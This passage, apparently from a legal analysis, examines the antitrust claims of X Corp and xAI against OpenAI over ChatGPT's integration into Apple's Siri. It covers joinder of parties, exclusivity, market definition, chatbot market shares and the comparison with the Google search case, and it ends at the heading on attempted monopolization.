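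According to Dawn's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk's suit over AI competition* (2025), the plaintiffs also argued that Apple would have no reason to avoid featuring X and Grok more prominently if it had no deal with OpenAI. This allegation is the main link between OpenAI and the App Store. If Apple had no other reason, its treatment of the two apps would suggest that it was keeping a promise to OpenAI.

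X Corp and xAI's own smartphone theory is that Apple fears super apps and that X could become one. On that theory, Apple would want to hold X and Grok back even if OpenAI did not exist. This independent motive helped their monopolization claims while Apple was a defendant, but it weakens the case against OpenAI because it makes a shared plan less likely. Apple could have had both reasons, so the argument is not a complete defense, but a jury should be reluctant to infer an agreement from Apple's conduct alone.

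Direct evidence would be much better. A contract term promising ChatGPT favorable treatment in the App Store would make at least that treatment part of the deal. Messages in which OpenAI asked Apple to delay Grok, or Apple said it had done so, could connect OpenAI to the review times. Without such evidence, X Corp and xAI could compare how Apple treated chatbots before and after June 2024. They couldn't use Grok for this comparison, because its standalone iPhone app came out only in January 2025. They would have to look at older apps and still explain why DeepSeek and Gemini did so well.

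X Corp and xAI could also use the App Store evidence without proving that OpenAI was involved in how Apple ran the store. OpenAI can defend the Siri deal by pointing out that iPhone owners are free to download another chatbot. If Apple made those chatbots hard to find or slow to update, downloading one was a poorer alternative than that defense implies. X Corp and xAI could then argue that being built into Siri mattered more. A judge might allow the evidence for that purpose while telling the jury not to blame OpenAI for Apple's decisions.

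The plaintiffs can legitimately use the App Store allegations to help show how much the Siri deal hurt rivals, but this would not make the App Store decisions unlawful or make OpenAI pay for any losses they caused. On the public evidence, this is the best use the plaintiffs have for the allegations, because nothing reported so far shows that OpenAI asked for Grok's treatment in the store or even knew about it before Musk complained.

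### What happens to the smartphone market

No defendant now faces a claim that it monopolized the smartphone market by itself. Counts 2 and 3 cannot simply pass to OpenAI, which did not sell phones and had no share of that market to protect. Smartphones remain relevant only through the claims that Apple and OpenAI acted together.

Under Section 1, OpenAI can in principle be liable for harm to competition in a market where it does not compete. In *Spectators' Communication Network v. Colonial Country Club* (2001), a case about radio broadcasts for spectators at golf tournaments, the Fifth Circuit held that a company with no direct interest in suppressing competition can still be part of a conspiracy if a partner with such an interest enticed or pressured it into knowingly helping. X Corp and xAI could argue that Apple wanted to weaken possible super apps and enticed OpenAI into helping by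 offering ChatGPT a place in Siri.

That decision gives X Corp and xAI a legal basis for the claim, but they still have to prove the facts. OpenAI had an obvious reason to want ChatGPT on the iPhone, which was to reach more users, so they would have to show that it also knowingly helped restrict competition between phones. The claim is more plausible if OpenAI accepted a term that kept other chatbots out and understood why Apple wanted it. If the contract left Apple free to add Grok right away, it would be hard to show that OpenAI knowingly joined a plan to restrict competition.

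The conspiracy count is even harder to prove because it requires a specific intent to monopolize. According to Law360's summary, X Corp and xAI told the court in October 2025 that Apple and OpenAI were trying to preserve "their respective monopolies". But OpenAI could intend to protect its own market without intending to protect Apple's. The plaintiffs' best answer is probably that ChatGPT's place in Siri became more valuable to OpenAI as more people owned iPhones. However, OpenAI also wanted people to use ChatGPT on Android phones, and in May 2025 it announced that it was buying io to develop its own hardware. Its hardware plans seem at odds with a scheme to keep people on Apple's devices, although plans made in 2025 do not establish what OpenAI intended when it signed in 2024.

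X Corp and xAI could win Count 1 without the smartphone argument by proving that the deal unlawfully harmed competition among chatbots and that they were injured themselves. Focusing on chatbots would spare them from proving Apple's power over phones in a trial where Apple is not a defendant. They may not want to drop the smartphone argument entirely, because X Corp's claim of harm depends partly on the idea that Apple and OpenAI held back super apps.

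X Corp and xAI can still use the alleged 65% iPhone share. In the claims against Apple, they used it to argue that Apple had a smartphone monopoly. In the chatbot claims, it can help show how many people Apple could reach with a built-in ChatGPT. It needs some adjustment for that purpose because the share of US phones that are iPhones differs from the share of chatbot users whom rivals lost the chance to reach. Many older iPhones could not run the feature, and many owners of newer ones may never have switched it on.

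Apple still faces a smartphone monopoly case in New Jersey, where the US Justice Department and a group of states sued it in March 2024. They cited super apps as one example of technology that Apple had suppressed. The judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025. A government win there would not establish the smartphone theory against OpenAI. The Clayton Act lets private plaintiffs use certain final judgments from government cases as initial proof of a violation, but only against the defendant that lost. OpenAI is not a defendant in New Jersey, so X Corp and xAI would still have to prove their own case about smartphones in Fort Worth.

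## Proving an unlawful agreement when one party to it has left the case

X Corp and xAI can sue OpenAI over its agreement with Apple without suing Apple. Their bigger problem, which they had before Apple left the case, is that they must show the agreement kept other chatbots out of Siri. Apple and OpenAI both deny that it was exclusive.

### Whether Apple has to be a defendant

Rule 19 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure determines who must take part in a lawsuit. A missing person or company is a "required party" in either of these situations:

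- The court cannot give the existing parties complete relief without it.
- It claims an interest in the subject of the case, and a decision in its absence could harm that interest or leave an existing party with conflicting obligations.

If a required party is missing, the judge orders it to join. The judge considers dismissing the case only if the party cannot be joined, for example because the court has no power over it.

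Partners in an antitrust violation usually fall outside this rule. In *Temple v. Synthes*, the spinal implant case, the Supreme Court called the principle long established and reversed a Fifth Circuit decision that had gone the other way. It cited *Lawlor*, the antitrust case about movie posters, among other precedents. The Court had also applied the principle in *Georgia v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1945), in which the state of Georgia accused a group of railroads of fixing freight rates, and said that a plaintiff who wants a court order against a conspiracy need not sue every conspirator.

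*Ward v. Apple* (2015) has the most similar facts. iPhone owners sued Apple alone, alleging that it had secretly made AT&T the phone's only carrier for five years and that the two companies had conspired to monopolize voice and data service for iPhones. The trial judge dismissed the case because AT&T was missing, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. Apple had argued that AT&T was a required party because the case threatened AT&T's reputation and contract rights and might attract regulators. The court held that the concerns about reputation and regulators were not enough, and that Apple had not shown a threat to any contract right. It did not rule out that an absent conspirator could be a required party in another case.

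*Ward* does not bind Judge Pittman, but Fifth Circuit decisions support the same conclusion. In *Nottingham v. General American Communications* (1987), the court said that Rule 19 does not require a plaintiff to join everyone who shares responsibility for a wrong. In *Impax Laboratories v. FTC* (2021), an antitrust case, the Federal Trade Commission had accused two drug companies, Endo and Impax, of unlawfully agreeing to delay a generic painkiller. Endo settled, Impax contested the case alone, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the finding that their agreement was unlawful. Endo's absence did not prevent that ruling, although Rule 19 was not at issue because the case began inside the agency.

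OpenAI would have a better argument if X Corp and xAI asked the court to cancel the contract, because courts are much stricter about missing parties in such cases. In *Lomayaktewa v. Hathaway* (1975), the Ninth Circuit refused to let members of the Hopi Tribe challenge a coal lease without the tribe, which had signed it. An order canceling the ChatGPT deal would take away Apple's rights under it, so Apple might be a required party. Even then, the case would probably continue, because Pittman could bring Apple back for that one question or limit his order to OpenAI's own conduct, and the claim for damages would be unaffected.

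### What the agreement says about other chatbots

Nobody disputes that Apple and OpenAI made an agreement. OpenAI presumably has a signed copy, so X Corp and xAI do not need Apple in the case to prove its terms. But the deal as announced added a chatbot to the iPhone and did not exclude any others. To win, X Corp and xAI have to prove that the deal was exclusive, or at least that it limited Apple's freedom to add other chatbots.

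X Corp and xAI set out their claim of exclusivity in paragraphs 71 to 78 of the complaint. They also rely on testimony from Google that it could not get a deal to put its chatbot, Gemini, in Siri. According to MLex's *Apple files reply supporting dismissal of X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025), Apple told the court that the crux of these allegations was that the iPhone had no other built-in chatbot and that Apple had turned down many chatbots.

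Google's experience is weaker evidence of an unlawful agreement than it may seem. Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified in the Google search case in 2025 that Google had proposed terms that Apple would not accept and had not agreed to with OpenAI. If he was right, those terms are enough to explain why Google had no deal, without any promise from Apple to OpenAI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, testified in the same case that he hoped to reach a deal with Apple that year, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought a contract with OpenAI prevented it. Neither man's testimony explains why Apple left out Grok, but in June 2024 Grok was available only to paying users of X, which made it an unlikely first choice for a feature on millions of phones.

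Apple and OpenAI both deny exclusivity, but on slightly different grounds. Apple told the court that the complaint did not allege any agreement barring it from working with other chatbots, according to CTV News, and that antitrust law did not require it to partner with all of them at once, according to MLex. Its public statements support its claim that it always meant to add others. On the day of the announcement in June 2024, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said the company looked forward to adding other models and named Gemini as an example.

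OpenAI focused on the plaintiffs' legal theory. It accused X Corp and xAI of dismissing what "the agreement actually says" as "legally irrelevant", according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025). OpenAI said the plaintiffs were wrong to believe that the law required them to allege only that no other chatbot was built into the iPhone and that Apple had so far declined certain others.

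### Exclusivity in practice

X Corp and xAI are right that an agreement can be exclusive without an exclusivity clause. The Supreme Court said in *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961) that a contract counts as exclusive if its practical effect is to prevent a buyer from using a competitor's goods. It relied on *United Shoe Machinery v. United States* (1922), in which a company leased machines to shoe factories on terms that penalized them for using other machines but did not forbid it. In *ZF Meritor v. Eaton* (2012), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied the same reasoning to rebates. Eaton, the dominant maker of heavy truck transmissions, had given truck makers better terms if they bought most of their transmissions from it.

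In both *United Shoe* and *ZF Meritor*, the contracts contained terms that made it costly to deal with a competitor. The courts did not infer exclusivity just because competitors had failed to win the business. Apple made this point in its reply, arguing that every case X Corp and xAI cited involved provisions that "demanded exclusivity expressly or in practice". Apple and OpenAI have the stronger argument, because if a competitor's absence were enough to prove exclusivity, any company that hired one supplier and was slow to hire a second would have made an exclusive agreement.

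A refusal to deal can be part of an agreement if someone else asked for it. In *MM Steel v. JSW Steel* (2015), a jury found that established steel distributors had conspired to cut off a new one, and two of them had pressed steel mills not to supply it. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict against one mill, JSW, which had given in to a threat from the distributors, but threw out the verdict against another, Nucor, which had its own long-standing reasons for favoring existing customers. That was a different kind of conspiracy, which courts condemn automatically, but the same reasoning about evidence applies here. X Corp and xAI need to show that Apple kept Grok out at least partly because of a commitment to OpenAI.

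The contract is the obvious place to start. A clause barring other chatbots for a year or two would prove that the deal was exclusive, and a right for OpenAI to approve or delay them might do so too. A payment that stopped when Apple added a competitor would also be good evidence, but Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that Apple was not paying OpenAI and regarded exposure on its devices as sufficient compensation. Messages in which Apple cited its obligations to OpenAI when it turned down another company would also help a great deal. OpenAI would know of these messages only if Apple had shared them, so the plaintiffs would depend more on Apple for them than for the contract.

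Without proof of this kind, the plaintiffs are complaining about Apple's own choice of partner, which Section 1 does not cover. The European Union's Digital Markets Act could cover it, because the Act lets regulators impose duties on large platforms without proving an agreement, and its list of services includes virtual assistants. But the European Commission has never designated a virtual assistant under the Act, according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026).

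### Gemini and other chatbots in Siri

Apple has since made a major deal with Google, one of OpenAI's competitors. The two companies announced in January 2026 that Gemini models would underpin Apple's own AI, including a new version of Siri. Unlike ChatGPT, which appears in Siri under its own name as an outside service that users can consult, Gemini works inside Apple's assistant, so iPhone owners who use it are still talking to Siri.

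Apple also planned to let people choose between outside chatbots, according to several press reports. In March, MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) described an iOS 27 feature called Extensions that would send requests to the chatbot the user chose. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) described a similar plan for writing text and editing images, citing unnamed people who knew of it. Any AI provider could take part by adding support for Extensions, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026). In principle, that would include Grok.

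But Apple did not announce Extensions at its developer conference that June. Pritchard (2026) called it a "very important feature still missing from iOS 27" in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*. The new Siri app let users switch between Siri and ChatGPT. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch* treated support for other chatbots as something Apple might add later.

Apple released iOS 27 to the public on 14 September 2026, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). X Corp and xAI dropped Apple from the case the same day, though nothing public connects the two events. Also that day, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported that someone studying the software had found a mechanism that lets Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, appear in Siri the same way ChatGPT does. The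 code shows that Apple has built support for more than one outside chatbot, but not that iPhone owners could choose Claude at launch. MacRumors described only ChatGPT as built in.

This history only partly helps OpenAI. The Google deal makes it unlikely that OpenAI's contract barred Apple from working with any other AI company, at least by 2026. But the contract could still have made ChatGPT the only outside chatbot while leaving Apple free to choose any model for Siri itself. Extensions would be better evidence against such a term, but Apple had not announced it by the time iOS 27 came out.

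MacRumors' March article is weak evidence that Apple's contract with OpenAI was exclusive. The article predicted that OpenAI would "no longer have an exclusive partnership with Apple" after the change, which favors X Corp and xAI. But it did not quote the contract, and journalists often call an arrangement exclusive when they mean that only one company has it so far. If the contract did include a period of exclusivity that ended around the release of iOS 27, its text will show that.

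Opening Siri to other chatbots would not end a claim for past harm. ChatGPT reached iPhone users in December 2024 and was still the only outside chatbot in Siri when iOS 27 came out 21 months later. If an unlawful agreement kept other chatbots out for any of that time, X Corp and xAI can seek damages for the business they lost. OpenAI can reply that the arrangement was too short to do much damage. In *Roland Machinery v. Dresser Industries* (1984), the federal appeals court in Chicago said that exclusive contracts that either side can end within a year are presumptively lawful, because competitors can soon bid for the business. The length of OpenAI's contract, and how easily Apple could leave it, may matter as much as whether it was exclusive.

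A claim of continuing harm looks weaker. In a similar case, *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the government challenged agreements that rewarded Apple for buying its modem chips from Qualcomm. The Ninth Circuit noted that Apple had ended those agreements years earlier, which left nothing for a court to prohibit. X Corp and xAI could still argue that Apple's deal with OpenAI remains in force and that Grok is still outside Siri. But if Apple lets in Claude and Gemini and still excludes Grok, the most likely explanation will be Apple's own view of Grok, because OpenAI would have little reason to accept its two strongest competitors and insist on keeping out xAI.

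### Harm, benefits and alternatives

Proof of exclusivity would not be enough to win. Exclusive contracts are common and usually lawful, so X Corp and xAI would still have to prove their claim under the rule of reason.

X Corp and xAI must first show harm to competition among chatbots, not just to Grok. *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) is an awkward precedent for them. A telephone company's purchasing arm had switched suppliers of equipment-removal services, allegedly as part of a scheme to overcharge customers. The Supreme Court held that a buyer's decision to favor one supplier, even for a bad reason, is not automatically unlawful. The losing supplier must prove harm to the competitive process itself. Apple's choice of ChatGPT over Grok looks similar, although X Corp and xAI allege that it also shut out every other chatbot.

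OpenAI's main answer on harm is that iPhone users can still reach every other chatbot, as MLex reported. X Corp and xAI can respond that Microsoft lost its antitrust case even though people could still download Netscape's browser. The comparison works only if Siri is a similarly important route to users for chatbots, which depends on how much business went through it. Siri's importance looks doubtful because ChatGPT was already very popular through its own website and app before Apple added it to the iPhone.

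If X Corp and xAI prove harm, OpenAI must show a benefit. It can easily show that the integration was useful, but X Corp and xAI object to the exclusivity, not the integration itself, so OpenAI would need to explain what exclusivity added. It might argue that Apple could test a single partner more thoroughly, or that OpenAI would not have invested in the work if a competitor could appear beside it on the first day. The law allows OpenAI to argue this while also denying that the deal was exclusive, but jurors may wonder why it is defending a restriction that it says did not exist.

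X Corp and xAI would then have to identify a less restrictive way to get the same benefit. The reported Extensions feature is an obvious candidate. In *Impax*, the Fifth Circuit accepted industry practice as part of the evidence that the drug companies could have settled their dispute without the harmful payment. Apple's later plans could be similar evidence. OpenAI will answer that a design Apple was still finishing in 2026 was not available in 2024, when Apple was in a hurry to add AI to the iPhone. The Supreme Court also warned in *Alston* that companies do not have to use the least restrictive means of achieving a legitimate goal.

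Apple's exit may slightly help X Corp and xAI on this point. A federal rule of evidence often stops plaintiffs from using a defendant's later improvements to prove earlier wrongdoing. The Fifth Circuit held in *Dixon v. International Harvester* (1985) that the rule does not cover changes made by someone who is not a defendant. Because Apple is no longer a party, OpenAI would struggle to use the rule to keep Extensions out of the trial.

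### The conspiracy to monopolize

The conspiracy count requires a specific intent to monopolize, and it shares most of the difficulties of the Section 1 claim. The Supreme Court said in *NYNEX*, which also applies here, that agreements that do not harm the competitive process cannot amount to a conspiracy to monopolize. If the Section 1 claim fails because the deal did not harm competition, the conspiracy count should fail too.

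The smartphone half of the count requires proof that OpenAI wanted to protect the iPhone's dominance, which is doubtful for the reasons already given. The chatbot half requires proof that Apple wanted OpenAI to dominate chatbots. This is also doubtful, because a company that buys or distributes a product normally wants several suppliers competing for its business. If ChatGPT had no serious competitors, OpenAI could demand money or better terms from Apple for staying in Siri.

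X Corp and xAI can answer that Apple feared super apps more than it feared depending on OpenAI. That motive is coherent, but it fits badly with Apple's later choice of Google's technology for Siri. It would be strange for Apple to help OpenAI monopolize chatbots to protect the iPhone and then strengthen the AI business of Google, which makes Android, the main alternative to the iPhone. Apple's choices in 2026 are only indirect evidence of its intentions in 2024, but Federighi's mention of Gemini suggests that Apple was already considering Google's technology.

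Apple and OpenAI have also become opponents. Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets on 10 July 2026, alleging that it used stolen information to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*). The lawsuit makes it hard to believe that the two companies are still working together to protect each other's monopolies. OpenAI can also use it to argue that they never did, but that would go too far, since business partners often fall out and a later quarrel would not make a conspiracy formed in 2024 lawful.

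The count probably adds little to the plaintiffs' chances, even though it does not require proof of existing monopoly power. A jury convinced of a deliberate joint plan to shut out other chatbots would probably find for X Corp and xAI under Section 1 anyway.

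## The monopolization claims against OpenAI alone

X Corp and xAI also accuse OpenAI alone of monopolizing the chatbot market (Count 4) and of attempting to monopolize it. They don't have to prove Apple's motives for these claims, but almost all the exclusion they allege comes from OpenAI's deal with Apple, so the claims still depend on what Apple agreed to.

### The market for generative AI chatbots

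X Corp and xAI define the product market as generative AI chatbots, mainly in the United States. They mean general-purpose assistants that converse and write an answer to almost any request. They exclude search engines and specialized tools such as coding assistants and image generators.

Economists usually test a market definition by asking whether a single company that owned the whole market, in this case every chatbot, could profitably raise the price by about 5%. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would switch to something else, the proposed market is too narrow. Most people pay nothing for ChatGPT, so the experts in this case will probably have to imagine a drop in quality instead, such as tighter usage limits or more advertising.

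The Fifth Circuit has rejected narrow market definitions before, including in a case about an exclusive contract. In *Apani Southwest v. Coca-Cola* (2002), a seller of bottled water challenged Coca-Cola's exclusive deal with the city of Lubbock and tried to limit the market to venues the city owned. The court upheld the dismissal because the seller had not explained why the market should exclude all the other places that sold water in Lubbock.

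OpenAI's best objection is that the market should include search engines. People ask Google and ChatGPT many of the same questions, and Google now shows AI-written answers above its links. Including search would defeat the claim because ChatGPT is small next to Google. In August 2025 the search marketing company Ahrefs put ChatGPT at 0.19% of total web traffic and Google at 41.9%, according to PPC Land. That comparison understates how much people use ChatGPT, since a chatbot can answer a question without sending anyone to another website. Google would probably still be far ahead on a much fairer measure.

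X Corp and xAI can respond by citing the government's search case against Google. Judge Amit Mehta treated general search as a separate market in that case in 2024. A year later he found that chatbots had not replaced search engines, although he saw them as a possible threat. Two products can compete for some customers and still belong to separate markets, and a search engine is a poor substitute for a chatbot when someone wants a letter rewritten. A chatbot-only market is probably defensible for 2024 and 2025, but it gets harder to defend as Google merges search and chatbots.

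The exclusion of specialized tools matters less than the exclusion of Google Search, because adding them would reduce ChatGPT's share much less. These tools do compete with part of what chatbots offer, since the leading chatbots write code and several make pictures. Gemini's rise past ChatGPT in the App Store because of an image model suggests that some people choose a chatbot for its pictures.

Companies' internal documents often show whom they regard as competitors, and xAI may have lost some of its own. In a February 2026 brief, OpenAI relied on a sworn statement by xAI's former finance chief, who now works for OpenAI. He said that his messages with Musk covered Grok's performance against competing products, and that Musk set them to delete automatically within a week. He has an interest in the outcome, but if his account is right, xAI will have fewer documents to support its market definition.

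### ChatGPT's share

X Corp and xAI allege that OpenAI has about 80% of the market, measured by web use, and they cite an OpenAI executive's testimony that its share was 85% in 2024. The testimony is useful because it came from OpenAI's side, but a lawyer will want to know whether the executive was counting users, visits or revenue.

Outside estimates suggest that both figures were reasonable for their time. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 87.2% to 68% in the year to December 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in*. The 80% in the August 2025 complaint is between those two shares.

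ChatGPT's share has kept falling. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* put it at around 53% of worldwide visits, down from roughly 76% a year earlier. The newest figures, for October 2026, are in *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a report by the marketing company Momentic. Fortune (2026) published estimates for phone apps by the data company Apptopia.

| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok | Source |
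|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits | December 2024 | 87.2% | 5.4% | not given | not given | The Decoder |
| Web visits | December 2025 | 68% | 18.2% | about 2% | 2.9% | The Decoder |
| Web visits | 2026 | about 53% | over 25% | not given | not given | Similarweb |
| Web visits to seven chatbots | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 1.9% | Momentic |
| Apps | January 2025 | 69.1% | 14.7% | not given | 1.6% | Fortune |
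| Apps | January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | not given | 15.2% | Fortune |

The October figure does not show that ChatGPT recovered, because Momentic counted visits to only seven chatbots, which makes each one's share look larger. Both 2026 web estimates are worldwide, while the complaint is mainly about the United States. Gemini was already the second most visited chatbot website there in November 2025, according to PPC Land, but the trial will need proper American figures.

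Market shares differ greatly between web and app data. Grok had about 3% of web visits at the end of 2025 and 15% of the app market a month later. ChatGPT looks much less dominant on phones, which is a problem for the plaintiffs because their case is about a phone. Neither measure is likely to include requests that people sent to ChatGPT through Siri.

Meta AI is the hardest to measure. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* listed it among the chatbots whose growth was reducing ChatGPT's share. But many people use Meta AI inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and counts of website visits miss that use. X Corp and xAI would struggle to justify excluding it, since their case is about a chatbot built into another product.

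ChatGPT's share fell from 76% to 53%, but it did not lose visitors. The Next Web reported that total visits to generative AI sites rose 70%, to 9.5 billion a month. If that increase covers the same year as the fall in share, visits to ChatGPT grew by nearly a fifth while visits to other generative AI sites more than tripled.

### The date at which OpenAI needed monopoly power

Courts have no fixed threshold for monopoly power. The Fifth Circuit said in *Exxon v. Berwick Bay Real Estate Partners* (1984) that courts rarely find monopolization when the defendant has less than 70% of the market, and in *Domed Stadium Hotel v. Holiday Inns* (1984) that a defendant generally needs at least half. OpenAI's share of web visits was well above both levels when ChatGPT reached the iPhone in December 2024. It had fallen to just below 70% a year later and is now not far above 50%.

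To win damages, X Corp and xAI need to show that OpenAI had monopoly power when it used the deal to exclude rivals and when the plaintiffs suffered the resulting loss. They do not need to show that OpenAI has that power today. To get a court order about future conduct, they would have to show a continuing threat.

*FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025) shows how much the date can matter. The Federal Trade Commission challenged Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which were more than a decade old. The judge ruled that, because the FTC wanted a court order, it had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the decision. By then TikTok had become a major competitor, and the FTC lost. It has appealed. X Corp and xAI are in a better position on damages because they can ask a jury to look at 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI's share of web visits stayed comfortably above 70% for only about a year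 after the iPhone launch.

OpenAI will also argue that the later fall in its share shows it never had monopoly power. A high share is weak evidence of monopoly power if customers can leave easily. In *United States v. Syufy Enterprises* (1990), the Ninth Circuit ruled for a movie theater company that had bought nearly all its competitors in Las Vegas, because a small rival then expanded quickly and took much of its business. The jury could reasonably treat the growth of Gemini and Claude the same way. It could also decide that OpenAI had monopoly power in 2024 and lost it when Google made a better product.

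Prices provide little direct evidence either way. Momentic reported falling list prices in autumn 2026, including a new OpenAI model priced at US$1 per million input tokens (the pieces of text for which AI companies bill developers). Falling prices suggest competition, but they apply to developers, not to people who use ChatGPT for free.

Advertising may be more revealing, since seeing ads is one of the things users give in exchange for a free product. The Next Web reports that ChatGPT is "quietly filling with ads". If OpenAI could add them without losing many users, X Corp and xAI could call that a price increase by a company with market power. But ChatGPT's share was falling at the same time, which makes that argument harder.

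### Barriers to entry

A company with a large share can keep prices high only if something stops rivals from entering or expanding. The barrier that matters most to this case is access to user prompts, which X Corp and xAI say rivals need. On this view, the Siri deal raised an existing barrier by sending more prompts to OpenAI.

The growth of other chatbots is strong evidence against a barrier of that kind. Claude's share of chatbot web visits rose from about 2% in December 2025 to 11.7% in October 2026. The two estimates cover somewhat different groups of chatbots, but that could not explain most of the increase. Anthropic, which makes Claude, does not own a phone operating system, a search engine or a social network, and for almost all of that period Claude was not a built-in option in Siri. Similarweb called Claude the fastest-growing platform in the category.

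Grok's growth complicates xAI's claims. Similarweb (2026) estimated that visits to Grok's website rose 22,388% between January and December 2025, and linked the growth mainly to the release of the Grok 3 model. That percentage is almost meaningless because the site had so few visitors at the start. The app figures in Fortune are stronger evidence. They show Grok rising from 1.6% to 15.2% in the first full year that ChatGPT was built into the iPhone.

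X Corp and xAI can reply that the companies now gaining on OpenAI have unusual advantages in distribution. Google could promote Gemini through Android and its search engine, and Meta put its assistant in apps that billions of people already used. Their growth supports the plaintiffs' argument that built-in placement matters, but it does little to prove monopoly power, because a few rich rivals are enough to restrain OpenAI even if an ordinary start-up has no chance.

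The high cost of training a leading model is a more conventional barrier. In his 2025 decision on the Google remedy, Mehta called the investment flowing into generative AI "astonishing" and said the new companies were better placed to challenge Google than almost any traditional search company had been for decades. He was not deciding whether anyone could challenge OpenAI. But xAI also attracted this investment, and a jury may find it hard to believe that xAI could not afford to enter.

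According to OpenAI, xAI had not produced any internal documents about barriers to entry by February 2026. OpenAI also complained that it had received nothing to test the claim that the iPhone deal deprived Grok of essential training data. Months of discovery remained, so xAI may have produced such material since. To support the training-data claim, xAI would need evidence such as experiments showing how much Grok improved with more user prompts, or plans it dropped because it had too few prompts.

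### What OpenAI did to keep its position

ChatGPT already had about 87% of web visits in the month it reached the iPhone, so the deal with Apple cannot have created its dominance. X Corp and xAI need to argue instead that OpenAI used the deal to protect an existing monopoly.

ChatGPT lost 19 percentage points of market share in the first year of the integration, which again makes this difficult. X Corp and xAI can argue that it would have lost more without Siri. *Microsoft* gives them some support, because the court there required only that the unlawful conduct reasonably appeared capable of contributing significantly to Microsoft's power. The government did not have to reconstruct how the market would have developed without that conduct. But it was not seeking damages, and X Corp and xAI will also have to prove their own losses to collect any.

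OpenAI's conduct consisted mainly of signing the contract and supplying ChatGPT. Giving it to Apple for free is hard to challenge under *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), in which the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who objects to low prices must show that they were below cost and that the seller was likely to recover its losses later. X Corp and xAI have not built their case on pricing.

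X Corp and xAI's claim against OpenAI alone depends on whether OpenAI got Apple to restrict other chatbots. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), a newspaper with a near monopoly in an Ohio town refused to sell advertising space to businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. The Supreme Court held that this was an attempt to monopolize under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, although the advertisers had done nothing wrong. If OpenAI made ChatGPT available only on condition that Apple kept rivals out, X Corp and xAI could make a similar argument without showing that Apple wanted OpenAI to be a monopolist.

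If Apple was free to add Grok and chose not to, very little of Count 4 remains, because OpenAI would have done no more than win a valuable customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas held in its January order about OpenAI's source code that the alleged exclusion from the iPhone's operating system "sets the boundaries of relevant discovery". X Corp and xAI are therefore unlikely to have since built a separate case about OpenAI's other business practices.

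Count 4 has one legal advantage over the Section 1 claim. The *Microsoft* court said that a monopolist's exclusive contracts can sometimes be unlawful even if they close off less of the market than Section 1 usually requires. The plaintiffs would first have to prove both the monopoly and the exclusivity.

### The comparison with Google

*United States v. Google* is the closest precedent, and it also involved Apple as a business partner but not a defendant. The US Justice Department and a group of states accused Google of using contracts with Apple and other companies to protect its search engine. On 5 August 2024, Judge Mehta ruled in Washington that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results.

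Google had paid Apple to make Google the default search engine in Safari, the iPhone's web browser. Users could change the setting, but few did. Mehta found that the contracts covered about half of all US search queries. They gave Google a huge supply of queries to use in improving its search engine, denied rivals the scale they needed to compete, and discouraged Apple from developing its own.

X Corp and xAI can use three parts of that reasoning. Mehta found Google liable even though its partner Apple was not a defendant. He did not excuse Google because people were free to choose another search engine. He also accepted that a distribution deal can harm rivals by depriving them of user data, which is close to what xAI alleges about prompts.

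Mehta ruled on the remedy on 2 September 2025. He barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, and he allowed it to keep paying companies such as Apple for placement. In December he limited default contracts to one year at a time. The ban on exclusive contracts covers Gemini because Mehta worried that Google would use the same methods to dominate chatbots, but it does not apply to OpenAI.

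Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February. Both appeals went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which also decided *Microsoft*. Appeals of this size often take more than a year, so a ruling may not come before the Fort Worth trial in March 2027. Like *Microsoft*, the ruling would not bind Judge Pittman.

The facts of the two Apple deals are much less alike than the legal arguments:

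| | Google's deal with Apple | OpenAI's deal with Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | About US$20 billion from Google to Apple for 2022 | No reported payment to Apple for the placement |
| Contract terms | Google was the preset search engine throughout Safari | ChatGPT was an optional feature that required the user's consent; the parties dispute whether the deal was exclusive |
| Duration | A series of contracts going back to 2002 | Announced in June 2024 and launched that December; the length of the contract is not public |
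| Market share | 80% of US search queries in 2009 and almost 90% by 2020 | 87% of worldwide web visits in December 2024 and 57% of visits to seven leading chatbots in October 2026 |

The most important difference from Google's deal with Apple is in the contract terms. A question typed into Safari went to Google automatically, while Siri had to ask the user before using ChatGPT. Even if OpenAI's contract barred other chatbots, it secured a much less valuable position than the one Google had bought.

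The comparison with Google is also weaker because no payment from OpenAI to Apple has been reported, although the law doesn't require one. Google's money gave Apple a strong reason to keep the arrangement and turn down rivals. OpenAI seems to have offered Apple little beyond ChatGPT itself, which Apple could have replaced if another company had offered something better.

The deal's duration probably helps OpenAI, unless the contract has a long exclusive term. Google renewed its contracts for two decades while its share rose. OpenAI's deal was less than two years old when Apple announced its agreement with Google over Gemini, and a contract of about a year would resemble those Mehta still allows Google to sign.

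### Attempted monopolization

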